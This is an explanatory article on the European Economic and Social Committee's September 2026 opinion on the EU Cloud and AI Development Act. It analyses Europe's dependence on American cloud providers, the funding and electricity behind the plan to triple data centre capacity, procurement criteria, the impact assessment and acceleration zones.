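# The European Economic and Social Committee's warning on the EU Cloud and AI Development Act

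## The Committee, the proposal and Europe's reliance on foreign cloud firms

On 29 September 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, warned that the EU's push for more cloud and AI capacity could make Europe more dependent on foreign technology companies unless public money and purchasing go to European providers. The Committee was responding to the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Commission had proposed in June. It objected that the funding is unsecured, that the plan leaves open whether Europe can generate enough electricity for the new data centres, and that affected communities get too little say.

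The Committee was created by the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to let organised interests comment on proposed EU laws before Parliament and the Council decide whether to pass them. Its 329 members sit in three groups: employers, workers (mostly trade unionists) and civil society organisations, a loose category that includes farmers, consumer associations and environmental groups. National governments nominate the members, and the Council, where those governments meet, appoints them for renewable five-year terms.

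The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is based on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 114 on the single market and Article 173(3) on industrial competitiveness. Both require Parliament and the Council to consult the Committee before adopting a law. The proposal's preamble already cites the Committee's opinion, but the publication reference is blank because the opinion did not yet exist in June.

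Parliament and the Council may ignore the Committee's opinion after asking for it. They may also set a deadline and go ahead without an opinion if the Committee misses it. The warning's influence therefore depends on the strength of its arguments. The EESC's opinion, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, welcomes the aim of reducing dependence on non-European providers, and the Committee does not oppose the law.

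### Cloud computing, data centres and AI

Cloud computing customers rent processing power, storage or software from a provider on demand over a network, instead of owning the machines. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists three kinds of service. With infrastructure services, the customer rents raw computing, such as a virtual machine on which it installs its own operating system. Platform services add tools for building and running the customer's own applications. Application services are finished software, such as office programs or videoconferencing, used over the internet.

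Cloud servers run in data centres, buildings that provide them with power, cooling and network links. Some companies run data centres for their own use. Others, known as colocation operators, rent out space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own equipment. These customers are often the big cloud companies. The industry measures data centre capacity in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, because the power supply often determines how much computing a site can do.

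Hyperscalers, cloud companies that operate on a very large scale worldwide, lead the market. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the study of costs and benefits that accompanies the proposal, gives Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples.

AI developers need data centres both to train models and to run them. Training a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, means using thousands of specialised processors together to adjust billions of numerical parameters over an enormous body of text. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per request but continues for as long as people use the model. A small model can run on an ordinary computer, as EPRS notes, but a large one needs powerful servers. A company that wants to avoid the cloud has to buy and maintain those servers itself, which is expensive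 and makes it harder to expand or reduce capacity. In an earlier briefing, EPRS (2025) called the training and execution of large models "intensive and centralised". Companies that already own big data centres therefore have a head start in selling AI.

### Who supplies Europe's cloud

The European Commission says in the proposal that EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since. It also says that three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70% of the European market.

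The same percentages appear in Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), a release from an American market research firm, but with a slightly different scope. Synergy counts all of Europe, including the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020 and is one of the continent's two largest cloud markets. It gives the three American firms 70%, not more. It covers only infrastructure services, platform services and hosted private cloud (computing that a provider runs for a single customer). This excludes finished applications, where a few European firms such as SAP do well. For the EU alone, EPRS gave the three firms 65%. The Commission's figures are therefore best read as approximate, though no version of them makes the European position look much better.

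Synergy Research Group found that European providers' revenues in Europe more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. But the market grew sixfold over the same years, to €61 billion, and most of the growth went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have 2% of the market.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy's estimate that Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% was one point lower than a year before. Europe gains little from this decline, because the companies rising behind the top three include SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all American. SAP, at around 1%, is the only European company on Synergy's list. In November, Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) described the European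 alternatives as growing but still a fraction of the size of the three.

The European Commission attributes the gap between American and European cloud firms mainly to the Americans' head start and a wealthy early customer. AWS dates from 2002, and in 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency awarded it a contract worth $600 million. By the time European demand took off, the American firms had mature services to sell. Their size then helped them grow further, because data centres cost a great deal before they earn anything, and a company with many customers can spread that cost. Amazon offers around 200 different cloud services, while the French firms OVHcloud and Scaleway offer around 80. The Commission judges the European services to be of equal quality, but a customer has to combine several suppliers to match one American catalogue, which most prefer not to do. Leaving the large providers is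 also expensive, because they charge for moving data out and store it in proprietary formats.

The difference in spending is larger still. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud's capital expenditure for its whole 2025 financial year was €361 million.

The Commission nevertheless wants European providers to reach 30% of the European market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. That would return them to roughly their 2017 share. The Commission sees an opening in specialised AI services, where closeness to the customer helps, and in the growing number of buyers who want a supplier beyond the reach of foreign governments. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, is much more pessimistic. American providers invest some €10 billion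 in Europe every quarter, which he called "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger. He said this in July 2025, almost a year before the Commission published CADA, so his forecast is for a market without the new law.

### Two risks of dependence

Many European industries buy from abroad without anyone proposing a law about it. The Commission has two separate concerns about relying on foreign cloud firms, and a measure that protects against one may do nothing about the other.

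Foreign law can compel a provider to hand over data. Under the US CLOUD Act, American law enforcement can demand data in a criminal case from any provider within US jurisdiction, wherever the servers are. Investigators need valid legal process, and they need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain the contents of communications. For intelligence purposes, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct American communications companies to supply information on foreigners outside the United States. Neither procedure requires the involvement of a European judge. The European Commission also cites a Microsoft representative who told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without authorisation. His testimony concerned what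 American law permits and is not evidence that such a transfer has taken place.

A decision taken abroad can also interrupt a service. The Commission's main example is the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who it says lost access to services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft, the provider, has said that it never suspended its services to the court itself. That makes the episode narrower than it can sound, but officials who might be sanctioned still have reason to worry.

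The Commission's other example is Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that serves the Dutch administration. Its systems support the digital identity check that 16.5 million people use to reach the tax office and other departments. Kyndryl, an American IT company, planned to buy Solvinity. No service had stopped, but the Commission is concerned that after such a purchase, a US policy affecting Kyndryl could lock most of the Dutch population out of their own government's websites. It is also concerned that a public body can end up with a foreign supplier without choosing one.

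A customer who encrypts stored data and keeps the keys has some protection against a foreign warrant, but none against a shutdown. A second supplier on standby helps with that, though it doesn't keep the data secret.

Ordinary outages are a separate problem, because the harm comes from so many customers relying on so few providers, whatever the providers' nationality. A Microsoft outage had just put European dependence back in the news when Euronews covered the subject in November 2026, but a European company with the same market share could fail just as badly.

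### Where the proposal came from and what is in it

CADA goes back to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. Draghi urged the EU to regain control over data and cloud services and to expand its computing capacity at home. In April 2025 the Commission took up this advice in a strategy paper, the AI Continent Action Plan, which said the EU should triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. A public consultation that spring and summer drew 436 responses. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its proposal for a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt it.

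The European Commission divides the substance into three parts:

- **Research and development.** The EU and the member states would jointly support projects in cloud technology and AI, from energy-efficient computing to the most advanced models.
- **Data centre capacity.** Member states would designate acceleration zones, areas where data centres get faster permits, and the Commission could pick out individual projects as strategic and so eligible for extra support.
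- **Autonomy.** Cloud services could earn one of four grades, the Union assurance levels, for their protection against foreign control and interruption, and public bodies would have to buy services with at least the lowest grade, or a higher one where public order is at stake.

The Committee's fear of deeper dependence mostly concerns the capacity part of the proposal. The Commission reasons that a shortage of data centres in the EU forces European businesses to use the infrastructure of foreign hyperscalers, so building more should reduce this dependence. But its impact assessment counts capacity provided by non-EU companies, and it acknowledges that non-European cloud companies are driving the current expansion. If AWS opens a data centre in Spain, the EU's capacity rises without increasing the market share of European providers, and the CLOUD Act applies to the servers there just as it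 does to those in Virginia.

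## What the Committee's opinion says

The EESC's warning depends on how the EU uses funding and public procurement (purchasing by public bodies). Most of the opinion's key points are therefore requests to change the Commission's text or add commitments to accompany it.

### How the Committee prepared the opinion

A study group of members in the Committee's section for the single market, production and consumption drafted the opinion. After a study group prepares an opinion, the full Committee adopts it by simple majority at one of its nine plenary sessions a year, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's report *European Economic and Social Committee Holds 600th Plenary Session*.

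The Committee most likely adopted this opinion in late September 2026. The warning came out on 29 September, after the plenary session of 23 and 24 September (EESC meeting notice, *608th Plenary Session*, 2026) and before the next session began on 21 October (EESC, *609th Plenary Session*, 2026).

The key points don't include a vote count or name the rapporteur (the member who leads the drafting). A count would be useful because the Committee's employers and trade unionists have split over AI before. BIA's *EESC EMPLOYERS' GROUP LODGES COUNTER-OPINION*, a notice from the Bulgarian Industrial Association, describes a split over an opinion on "pro-worker AI". The employers voted against the opinion and proposed their own text, in which they argued that existing law was enough. They lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, but the vote was close enough for the Committee to attach their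 text to the official opinion. Some of the requests on CADA, such as a bigger role for trade unions in planning and training, might have divided the groups in the same way. The key points don't mention a counter-opinion.

The EESC also applied its Youth Test to this opinion, which means it involved youth organisations in the drafting. Interested organisations choose one to represent them all while the Committee prepares its opinion, and here they chose ESDN Youth. It is hard to tell what difference this made, since none of the key points mentions young people.

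### The argument about dependence

The Committee sums up its main argument in a single sentence and leaves out the steps in between. They are probably these:

1. CADA would get more data centres built in the EU, and sooner, and would encourage people to use more cloud and AI services.
2. Foreign companies are best placed to meet the new demand, because they have the most money, the most customers and the widest range of services.
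3. Unless public funding and procurement favour European providers, foreign companies will therefore take most of the growth.
4. Europe will then depend on them more than it does today.

The Commission, by contrast, expects more capacity to help reduce dependence. EPRS also links the two, describing the shortage of computing capacity and the reliance on foreign providers as consecutive stages of one value chain. A European cloud company cannot grow without data centre space, but its larger competitors want that space too, and adding capacity does not guarantee that the European company will get it.

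Whether the fourth step follows depends on what "more dependent" means. Suppose the European cloud market triples while the three largest American companies keep their share of roughly 70%. European providers' sales would also triple, and Europe would be no more dependent as measured by market share. But three times as much computing would be exposed to foreign court orders or sanctions. For the American share to rise, those companies would have to win more than 70% of the new business. European providers did lose share in a growing market between 2017 and 2022, but their share has held steady since. The recent figures therefore support the Committee better if "more dependent" refers to the amount of European activity that relies on foreign firms than if it refers to those firms' market share.

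One objection is that much of this dependence would grow even without CADA, because a European business that cannot find capacity nearby may rent it from an American provider's data centre outside the EU. New data centres in the EU would deepen dependence only if they led people to use foreign services for work they would otherwise have done on their own machines, with a European supplier, or not at all. There could still be a lot of such work, since the Commission wants many more businesses and public bodies to use AI.

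### Funding that nobody has secured

The EESC objects that CADA relies on funding that has not yet been agreed, much of it from the EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. It wants the financing "secured rather than assumed" and makes three requests.

The opinion recommends making cloud and AI infrastructure a protected priority in that budget, with enough money to meet the law's capacity targets. Protection would presumably stop negotiators from cutting this funding first when they need savings.

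The Committee also asks the Commission to publish a single overview of available EU financing. Article 7 of the proposal requires member states to adopt national cloud and AI strategies by a deadline, and the overview should come out before then. Otherwise governments would have to plan without knowing how much the EU might contribute.

Finally, the Committee asks the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, to attract European institutional and private capital. Institutional investors include pension funds and insurers, which manage large sums and often look for steady returns over decades. The Committee wants these investors to treat data centres and cloud infrastructure as an investment class, as many already treat roads or property.

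The Committee had already called for a bigger EU budget. Its opinion *Multiannual financial framework 2028-2034* (2026), adopted in January by 209 votes to 5 with 4 abstentions, described the Commission's proposed increase as marginal and inadequate. If the total stays as proposed, protecting cloud and AI funding would mean deeper cuts elsewhere.

The Committee's main warning is that funding must support European providers, but in its key points on funding it asks only for more certain money and more European investors. A European pension fund can pay for a data centre whose operator then rents the whole building to Microsoft. Without a condition on who benefits, better funding could speed up the expansion that worries the Committee.

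### Electricity: connections and generation

The Committee treats connecting new data centres to the grid and generating enough electricity to supply them as separate problems.

The opinion recommends a strict obligation on network operators to tell applicants for a connection, within six months of a request, how much capacity is available. The answer may be that there is none, but that would still help a developer, who could look for another site instead of waiting in a queue.

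The EESC considers faster connections "no substitute for adequate power generation". It asks the Commission to assess whether EU electricity generation can keep pace with a tripling of data centre capacity. It objects that the plan sets this target without establishing whether generation can meet it, but doesn't claim that Europe will run short.

### A say for affected communities

The Committee proposes two changes to address the complaint that communities get too little say, one to national planning and one to how sites are chosen.

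The Committee wants member states to consult social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions), civil society and consumer organisations "meaningfully" when they write or substantially revise their national strategies. These are the kinds of organisation that sit on the Committee. They may well speak for people who live near a planned data centre, but consulting a national trade union or consumer association is not the same as consulting those residents.

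The second, more local remedy concerns acceleration zones, the areas with faster permits under Article 10 of the proposal. The EESC wants their designation to depend on a social and environmental impact assessment covering health, employment, and demand for energy and water. An assessment made before designation can still influence where the zone goes. The key points don't specify what should happen if the findings are bad. A government might have to choose another site, or it might only have to publish the assessment and carry on, which would give a community little protection.

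### Public purchasing

The Committee's requests on procurement relate most directly to its main warning. Article 32 of the proposal contains an award criterion called "Union added value". Public buyers use award criteria to score competing bids, and each criterion has a weight in the total score. The EESC recommends giving this one "significant weight", though the key points give no percentage.

The weight given to Union added value can decide who wins a contract. In an invented example, an American bid scores 90 out of 100 on price and quality and 0 on Union added value, while a European bid scores 80 on price and quality and 100 on Union added value. If Union added value counts for 5% of the total, the American bid wins by 85.5 points to 81. At 15%, the European bid wins by 83 to 76.5. Real bids would seldom differ so neatly, but a criterion with a very small weight will rarely change the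 winner.

Article 33 sets an objective of 25% for procurement from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The objective is indicative, so buyers should aim for it but do not have to reach it. The Committee wants it to become a "shared requirement", which could mean that the 25% applies to each public buyer, to each member state or to the EU as a whole. The change would do little for SAP and Deutsche Telekom, which are far too large to count as SMEs.

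At an EESC debate in January 2026 on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan for spreading the use of AI, speakers differed in how much they stressed European supply. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, praised the Committee's emphasis on European AI capabilities. He said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users while Europe's best models had a few million at most, and warned that this gap exposed Europe to data theft, restrictions on service and unfavourable terms of trade. Another participant, Mr Renda, wanted a pragmatic approach and said that "AI first should not mean EU only". A heavily weighted Union added value criterion would move procurement towards Reddel's position, but it could leave public bodies with European services that cost more or are less suited to the job.

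### Skills and the ability to do without the system

The Committee also wants employers' organisations and trade unions to help design the cloud and AI skills curriculum, presumably because these groups know which jobs are changing and what workers need to learn.

The opinion also warns that organisations adopting cloud and AI systems quickly may gradually lose the ability to operate and oversee them or, where necessary, to work without them. This risk would exist even if every provider were European. For example, a tax office might hand the checking of returns to an AI system. After some years, the staff who used to check them have left, and nobody remaining can do it by hand or notice the system's mistakes. If the service then stops, the office has nothing to fall back on during the days or months a second supplier may take to replace it. The key points propose no specific change in the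 law in response to this warning, which makes it easy to overlook.

### The separate opinion on digital dependencies

Alongside its work on CADA, the Committee was preparing a broader opinion on its own initiative, *Overcoming digital dependencies protects workers' rights and data*. A different section handled it, the one responsible for transport, energy, infrastructure and the information society. That section was scheduled to meet on 6 October 2026, and the plenary was to consider the text on 21 or 22 October. The Committee's page on the opinion gives these dates but no result, so the position it describes is best treated as a draft.

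The draft covers more kinds of technology than CADA. Besides cloud services and AI, it lists semiconductor production, operating systems and online platforms, and it describes the companies in control as mainly American and Asian. This matters for the remedy in the CADA opinion because, if a public body moves its data from Amazon to a European cloud company, that company may still run its service on foreign chips.

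The CADA opinion mostly discusses who supplies Europe and how to pay for the alternative. In the draft, the Committee also gives broader reasons for concern, arguing that dependence endangers democratic self-determination, data protection, workers' rights and security as well as economic resilience. It treats AI as especially critical, on the grounds that control over computing power, data and models will shape productivity, government and labour markets.

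The opinion calls for the EU to develop its own infrastructure under democratic governance, protect labour and information rights, and make digital sovereignty part of security and defence policy. Most of this lies well outside a law on data centres and cloud services, so Parliament and the Council would meet only part of these demands even if they accepted every change the Committee wants in CADA.

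## The target of tripling data centre capacity and the evidence for it

In its key points, the Committee asks how Europe would pay for tripling its data centre capacity and where the electricity would come from, but not whether Europe needs that much capacity. The Commission argues that it does, because it expects demand for data centre space in the EU to exceed supply until at least 2036.

The Commission set the target in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, before the impact assessment. The evidence below therefore supports a number the Commission had already chosen.

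### Capacity today

The European Commission puts the EU's data centre capacity in 2025 at 12.4 gigawatts (GW), so tripling it would mean about 37 GW. The 12.4 GW figure comes from a study by a consortium led by Technopolis Group, a consultancy. The researchers counted the commercial sites in a directory called Data Center Map, then added sites they found through a survey and hyperscalers' publicly known sites. They left out data centres that companies run for their own use.

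The Commission estimates that demand already exceeds this capacity by almost 3 GW. Only 7.4% of the space in Europe's top data centre markets is vacant, a record low. Average asking prices for a small colocation lease (100 kilowatts) have risen by 51% since 2022, and customers increasingly reserve space before a building opens. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how large the shortage is.

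The Commission's comparison with the United States is weaker evidence for the target. The Commission says that in 2025 the EU had 20% of the world's data centre capacity and the United States 42%, although their economies are of similar size. Those shares imply that the United States has a little under three times as much capacity per person as the EU, but the Commission also cites 2022 figures that give it twelve times as much as Europe. American data centres serve customers all over the world, so their capacity is a poor guide to how much Europe needs.

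### A few crowded hubs

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland hold 65% of the EU's data centre capacity, most of it around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. These cities have good network connections and many business customers nearby. Ireland also offered undersea cables to America and a low corporate tax rate. Once the first data centres were built there, others followed, even as land and grid connections became scarce.

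The crowding now limits growth. Grid operators in Ireland stopped accepting new data centres in Dublin for fear of overloading the network, which reportedly delayed €8 billion to €10 billion of investment. Municipalities around Amsterdam have imposed several building freezes. Elsewhere, the Commission worries about the delay caused by distance. Data takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. That could put a financial technology company in Warsaw at a disadvantage, though few people would notice the difference when using email.

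Tripling the EU's capacity would not solve this problem if developers kept building around the same cities, so the Commission wants a more even spread as well as a higher total.

### The forecast for 2036

The Commission expects capacity to grow by about 12% a year without the new law, reaching around 42 GW in 2036. It expects demand to grow by 13% a year to about 61 GW, leaving a gap of 19 GW. The Technopolis study also contains a low-growth scenario with a gap of 12 GW and a high-growth one with a gap of 23 GW. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about natural resources, technology, the sources of demand and how quickly the market responds.

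The forecast without the law assumes that today's policies continue. Permits would remain slow, most building would take place near existing hubs, and a lack of grid capacity would hold back several member states by the early 2030s.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rates, because small differences compound over eleven years. If demand grew by 10% a year instead of 13%, it would reach about 44 GW in 2036, and the gap would shrink to 2 GW. Few people can forecast annual growth in demand for AI computing to within three percentage points over a decade.

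It is also unlikely that almost a third of demand would go unmet for years, because prices would rise and some customers would use less computing or rent it outside the EU. The 19 GW figure is more useful as a measure of pressure on the market than as a prediction of how many customers will go without capacity.

The Commission expects the American hyperscalers Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. Meeting the EU's needs therefore includes meeting theirs, which gives the Committee's warning some support.

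### Two deadlines for one target

The European Commission's documents give different dates for tripling data centre capacity. The proposal's explanatory memorandum sets the aim of doing so "in the next five-to-seven years", which from June 2026 means between 2031 and 2033. Both the impact assessment and the proposal's financial statement give 2030. The documents all give 2035 as the date by which capacity should meet the EU's needs.

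Based on the Commission's forecast, capacity would triple by about 2035 even without the law, so the target is mainly about speed. Tripling between 2025 and 2030 would take growth of about 25% a year, twice the rate the Commission expects without the law, while tripling by 2033 would take about 15% a year.

The later deadline also fits the demand forecast better. If demand grows steadily by 13% a year, it will be about 29 GW in 2030 and won't reach 37 GW until 2032. Tripling capacity by 2030 would give Europe more than the Commission expects it to need then, unless demand grows unusually fast in the first few years.

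The law would probably come too late to have much effect by 2030. In a footnote to the impact assessment, the European Commission expects negotiations to finish by the end of 2027 and the law to enter into force in early 2029. It estimates that a data centre takes 32 months on average from planning to opening, and that the law would cut this to 18. A project that started under the new rules in early 2029 would open in mid-2030 at best. Even that looks optimistic, since the Commission also reports that a grid connection alone can take three to ten years.

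### The options for expanding capacity

The Commission compared three ways of expanding capacity. The first was voluntary cooperation, with a working group, a forum and guidelines for developers. Under the second, national governments would designate fast-track areas, which became the proposal's acceleration zones, and appoint a facilitator to help each project through the paperwork. Under the third, the Commission would choose the areas, and the EU would also fund research and strategic projects.

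| Option | Time saved per project | EU capacity in 2036 | Benefits for data centre operators over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | – | 42 GW | – |
| Voluntary cooperation | 10 days | 48 GW | €1–3.5 million |
| National fast-track areas | 14 months | 60 GW | €8–27 billion |
| EU-level fast-track areas | 3 months | 54 GW | €5–12 billion |

The Commission chose the national option and added the EU funding from the third option. Companies and public authorities had warned that approval at EU level would slow projects down, and that officials in Brussels would know less about local grids and communities. The Commission also expects people to accept data centres more readily when the decision is made closer to where they live.

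The national option would almost close the forecast gap, but the capacity figures are hard to reconcile with the time savings. Voluntary guidelines that save ten days per project would supposedly add 6 GW, about half of the EU's current capacity. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the Commission says the guidelines would increase capacity only "slightly".

The 60 GW figure for the national option is also open to question. Bringing every project forward by 14 months would raise capacity in 2036 from 42 GW to about 48 GW. The other 12 GW would have to come from projects that nobody would otherwise build. The Commission argues that faster permits would attract more investors by raising the annual return on a typical project from 9.86% to 10.70%. That is a reason to expect some extra projects, but it is much less certain that they would add another 12 GW.

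### Costs and benefits of the preferred package

The Commission also compared three options for reducing dependence on foreign providers. The mildest would define a sovereign cloud service as one protected against foreign control and interruption. The next would add voluntary risk assessments and purchasing criteria. The Commission preferred the most demanding option, which makes the risk assessments compulsory for public authorities. It also includes joint purchasing at EU level, wider use of open-source software and support for smaller companies.

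The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) promises that the benefits of the whole package will outweigh the costs, but gives no amounts. The full assessment contains these estimates for 2027 to 2036, discounted to present value:

| Who is affected | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operators | €8–27 billion | €7–31 million |
| Cloud and AI providers | €2–5.1 billion | €233–484 million |
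| Public authorities | €21–61 billion | €4–18 billion |
| Private companies in critical sectors | No estimate | €0.5–2.6 billion |
| European Commission | No estimate | €0.5–0.8 billion |

The benefits total roughly €31 billion to €93 billion and the costs €5 billion to €22 billion. The period starts in 2027, although the Commission doesn't expect the law to be in force until 2029.

About two thirds of the benefits are savings for public authorities, which have little to do with building data centres. A significant part of these savings would come from joint purchasing. The Commission assumes that authorities will buy 2% of their cloud and AI services this way at first and 20% after ten years. It also assumes that the discount will grow from 10% to between 20% and 40%. Joint purchasing would be voluntary, so the savings from it depend on how many authorities take part.

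### Three opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the internal body that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the one for the Act twice. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three of its opinions.

The department responsible for CADA submitted its first version on 10 December 2025, and the Board gave a negative opinion after meeting on 14 January 2026. The Board found that the department had not established why European cloud companies were uncompetitive, had not clearly defined a "sovereign" service, and had paid too little attention to the costs of adjusting to the new rules. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and asked for a better justification of the market share target for European providers.

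A revised version followed on 25 February. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board noted some improvements but gave a second negative opinion. It objected that the results appeared to be driven by assumptions the department itself had acknowledged were arbitrary, including the growth in European providers' market share and the extra price of sovereign services. The Board also found that the benefits appeared over-estimated and that the costs of moving to new services were incomplete. It concluded that the report "does not adequately inform the decision-making".

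A second negative opinion is normally final, but the department can ask the Commission's political leadership whether it may go ahead. The department submitted a third version on 30 April, and on 8 May the Board gave a positive opinion with reservations. The Board wanted the department to explain the purchasing criteria and the open-source rules more clearly, and to cover the cost of moving services more fully. It also questioned whether the assumptions about how many public services need each level of protection were representative. The Commission published its proposal less than four weeks later.

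### What the final version answers

The final version answers the complaint about vague definitions by setting out detailed conditions for each of the four assurance levels and explaining which kinds of provider could meet them. It also estimates that the rules would affect 6,400 public bodies and 25,600 private companies in critical sectors.

In response to the Board's questions about the purchasing criteria, the European Commission rewrote them to reward Union added value. It says the criteria should be "of ancillary and non-decisive value" in the overall tender, whereas the Committee wants them to carry significant weight.

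The Commission counted only part of the possible cost of moving public services from one cloud provider to another. Each move takes staff time, and the authority may have to run both versions for a while. The Commission calculated that the total could reach €86.3 billion if public bodies moved every cloud application that needs one of the three higher assurance levels. It considered this an extreme case and included only €3 billion to €15 billion, which covers all applications at the highest level and about half of those at the level below. With the full €86.3 billion, the package's costs would roughly equal the most optimistic estimate of its benefits.

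The Commission has a reasonable argument for the lower figure. Authorities replace their cloud contracts periodically anyway, so the law wouldn't cause every move. But the Commission also says that none of its measures obliges an authority to move an existing service, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal. According to the explanatory memorandum, authorities whose activities are relevant to public order "must only procure and use" services at the three higher levels. If that applies to services already in use, some authorities would have to move them.

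The Commission also still relies on arbitrary assumptions. It assumes that 70% of public-sector uses need only the lowest assurance level, 20% the second, 9% the third and 1% the highest. It took this split from discussions with three public authorities, which represent about 200 of the 6,400 bodies concerned. It now adds that the proportions are broadly in line with experience in France, Poland and Italy. That makes them more believable, but a modest change in the split could still add billions to the cost. The Commission tested best and worst cases for the most important measures instead of doing a full sensitivity analysis.

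The Board's approval is also weak evidence for the forecast behind the tripling target. In its first opinion, the Board asked for a better explanation of why Europe has too little capacity, but most of its detailed criticism concerned sovereignty, public purchasing and open source. None of the three opinions discusses the 19 GW gap.

At least one error remains in the published version. In a scenario where European providers keep 15% of the market, the European Commission gives their total revenue from 2025 to 2036 as €564 billion and that of non-European providers as €31,956 billion. Those amounts would give European providers a share of less than 2%. Dividing the second figure by ten gives 15%, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. The mistake doesn't affect the capacity forecast, but it is a reason to check the Commission's figures before relying on them. The evidence that data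 centre space is scarce today is fairly solid, but the estimates for 2036 and for the net benefit are much less reliable.

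## Acceleration zones: who may build and who is consulted

The Commission expects most of the law's extra capacity to come from acceleration zones. Articles 10 to 14 of the proposal set out who may build in these zones and whom governments must involve. Two of the Committee's complaints, about reliance on foreign companies and communities' lack of a say, depend largely on these articles.

### How a zone would work

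Under Article 10, every member state where companies are adding data centre capacity would have to designate at least one zone within six months of the law's entry into force. The government would also have to consider eight aspects of a site, including the size of the facilities that could go there, the capacity of the grid and telecoms networks, the potential to reuse waste heat, and the effect on the environment. It should prefer brownfield sites, land already used for industry or buildings. The article sets no minimum standard for any of these. A separate paragraph calls for an analysis of the zone's energy needs.

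Most of the time saving comes from Article 13. The government completes the zone-level planning procedures and environmental assessments, then issues one "aggregated baseline permit" for the whole zone. A company building there needs further permits only for activities the baseline permit doesn't cover, and the procedure for granting them may take no more than 12 months. The 12 months begin when the company submits a comprehensive application, so an authority could still delay a project by repeatedly asking for missing documents.

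Article 12 entitles the developer to help from a single information point throughout the life of the project. This office can coordinate building permits, environmental assessments, water authorisations and grid connection applications.

Suppose a government designates the site of a closed steelworks as an acceleration zone. It studies how several large data centres there would affect water and wildlife, and issues the baseline permit. Two years later, a company plans to build one data centre on the site. The baseline permit already allows a data centre there, so the company applies only for what remains, perhaps its emergency diesel generators, and gets a decision within a year.

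Projects in a zone would also automatically count as strategic under a separate proposed regulation on environmental assessments, which would give them access to faster procedures. Part of the promised speed therefore depends on Parliament and the Council adopting that regulation too.

### The operators' case for speed

Data centre companies had asked for much of this. CCIA Europe (2025), a technology industry association, put faster permits and adapted zoning rules at the top of its recommendations for the law. Microsoft called for "capping deadlines" in a meeting with an EU official, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*. Microsoft and Amazon pointed to the Spanish region of Aragón, which has a one-stop shop for environmental paperwork and has become a major data centre hub. Amazon is investing €33 billion there. Aragón also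 has a lot of open land, wind and sunshine, so the one-stop shop is probably not the only reason for its growth as a hub.

The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), which represents European and international operators, welcomed the proposal two days after the Commission published it. EUDCA (2026) argued that zones with ready access to key resources would remove one of the main barriers to construction. It also wants clearer timelines for each phase of permitting, so that investors can plan around decisions. It said permit procedures should respect local communities but didn't explain how.

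A deadline does not have to lower environmental standards. An authority can refuse a bad project in 12 months as well as in four years, and a quick refusal is cheaper for everyone. The deadline helps less where projects are held up by the grid, because the proposal's preamble excludes grid connection permits from the baseline permit, and a connection can take far longer than 12 months.

Critics also doubt that all the new buildings are needed. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, found that the EU sites of Digital Realty, a large American operator, were 69% occupied on average. That is much lower than the Commission's vacancy rate of 7.4% in the top markets would suggest. New buildings that are still filling up or sites outside the main hubs may explain part of the difference,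 and one company's figures are not enough to judge the whole market.

### Strategic projects and European chips

Article 14 lets the Commission designate individual data centres as strategic projects, after an open call for applications. This status is separate from the automatic one that comes with building in a zone. It makes a project a candidate for EU funding and lets national governments support it within the limits of state aid law. A project has to meet at least two of five criteria:

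- It directly supports essential public functions such as healthcare, education or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable, for example by adding clean generation and storage.
- It supports the use of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or manufactured in the EU.
- It addresses a major shortage of computing capacity in an area the Commission has identified, and contributes significantly to the local economy.

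None of the criteria concerns who owns the data centre. If Amazon built one with an innovative cooling system in a Polish region short of capacity, it could meet the second and fifth criteria, while a French company building a conventional data centre near Frankfurt might meet none.

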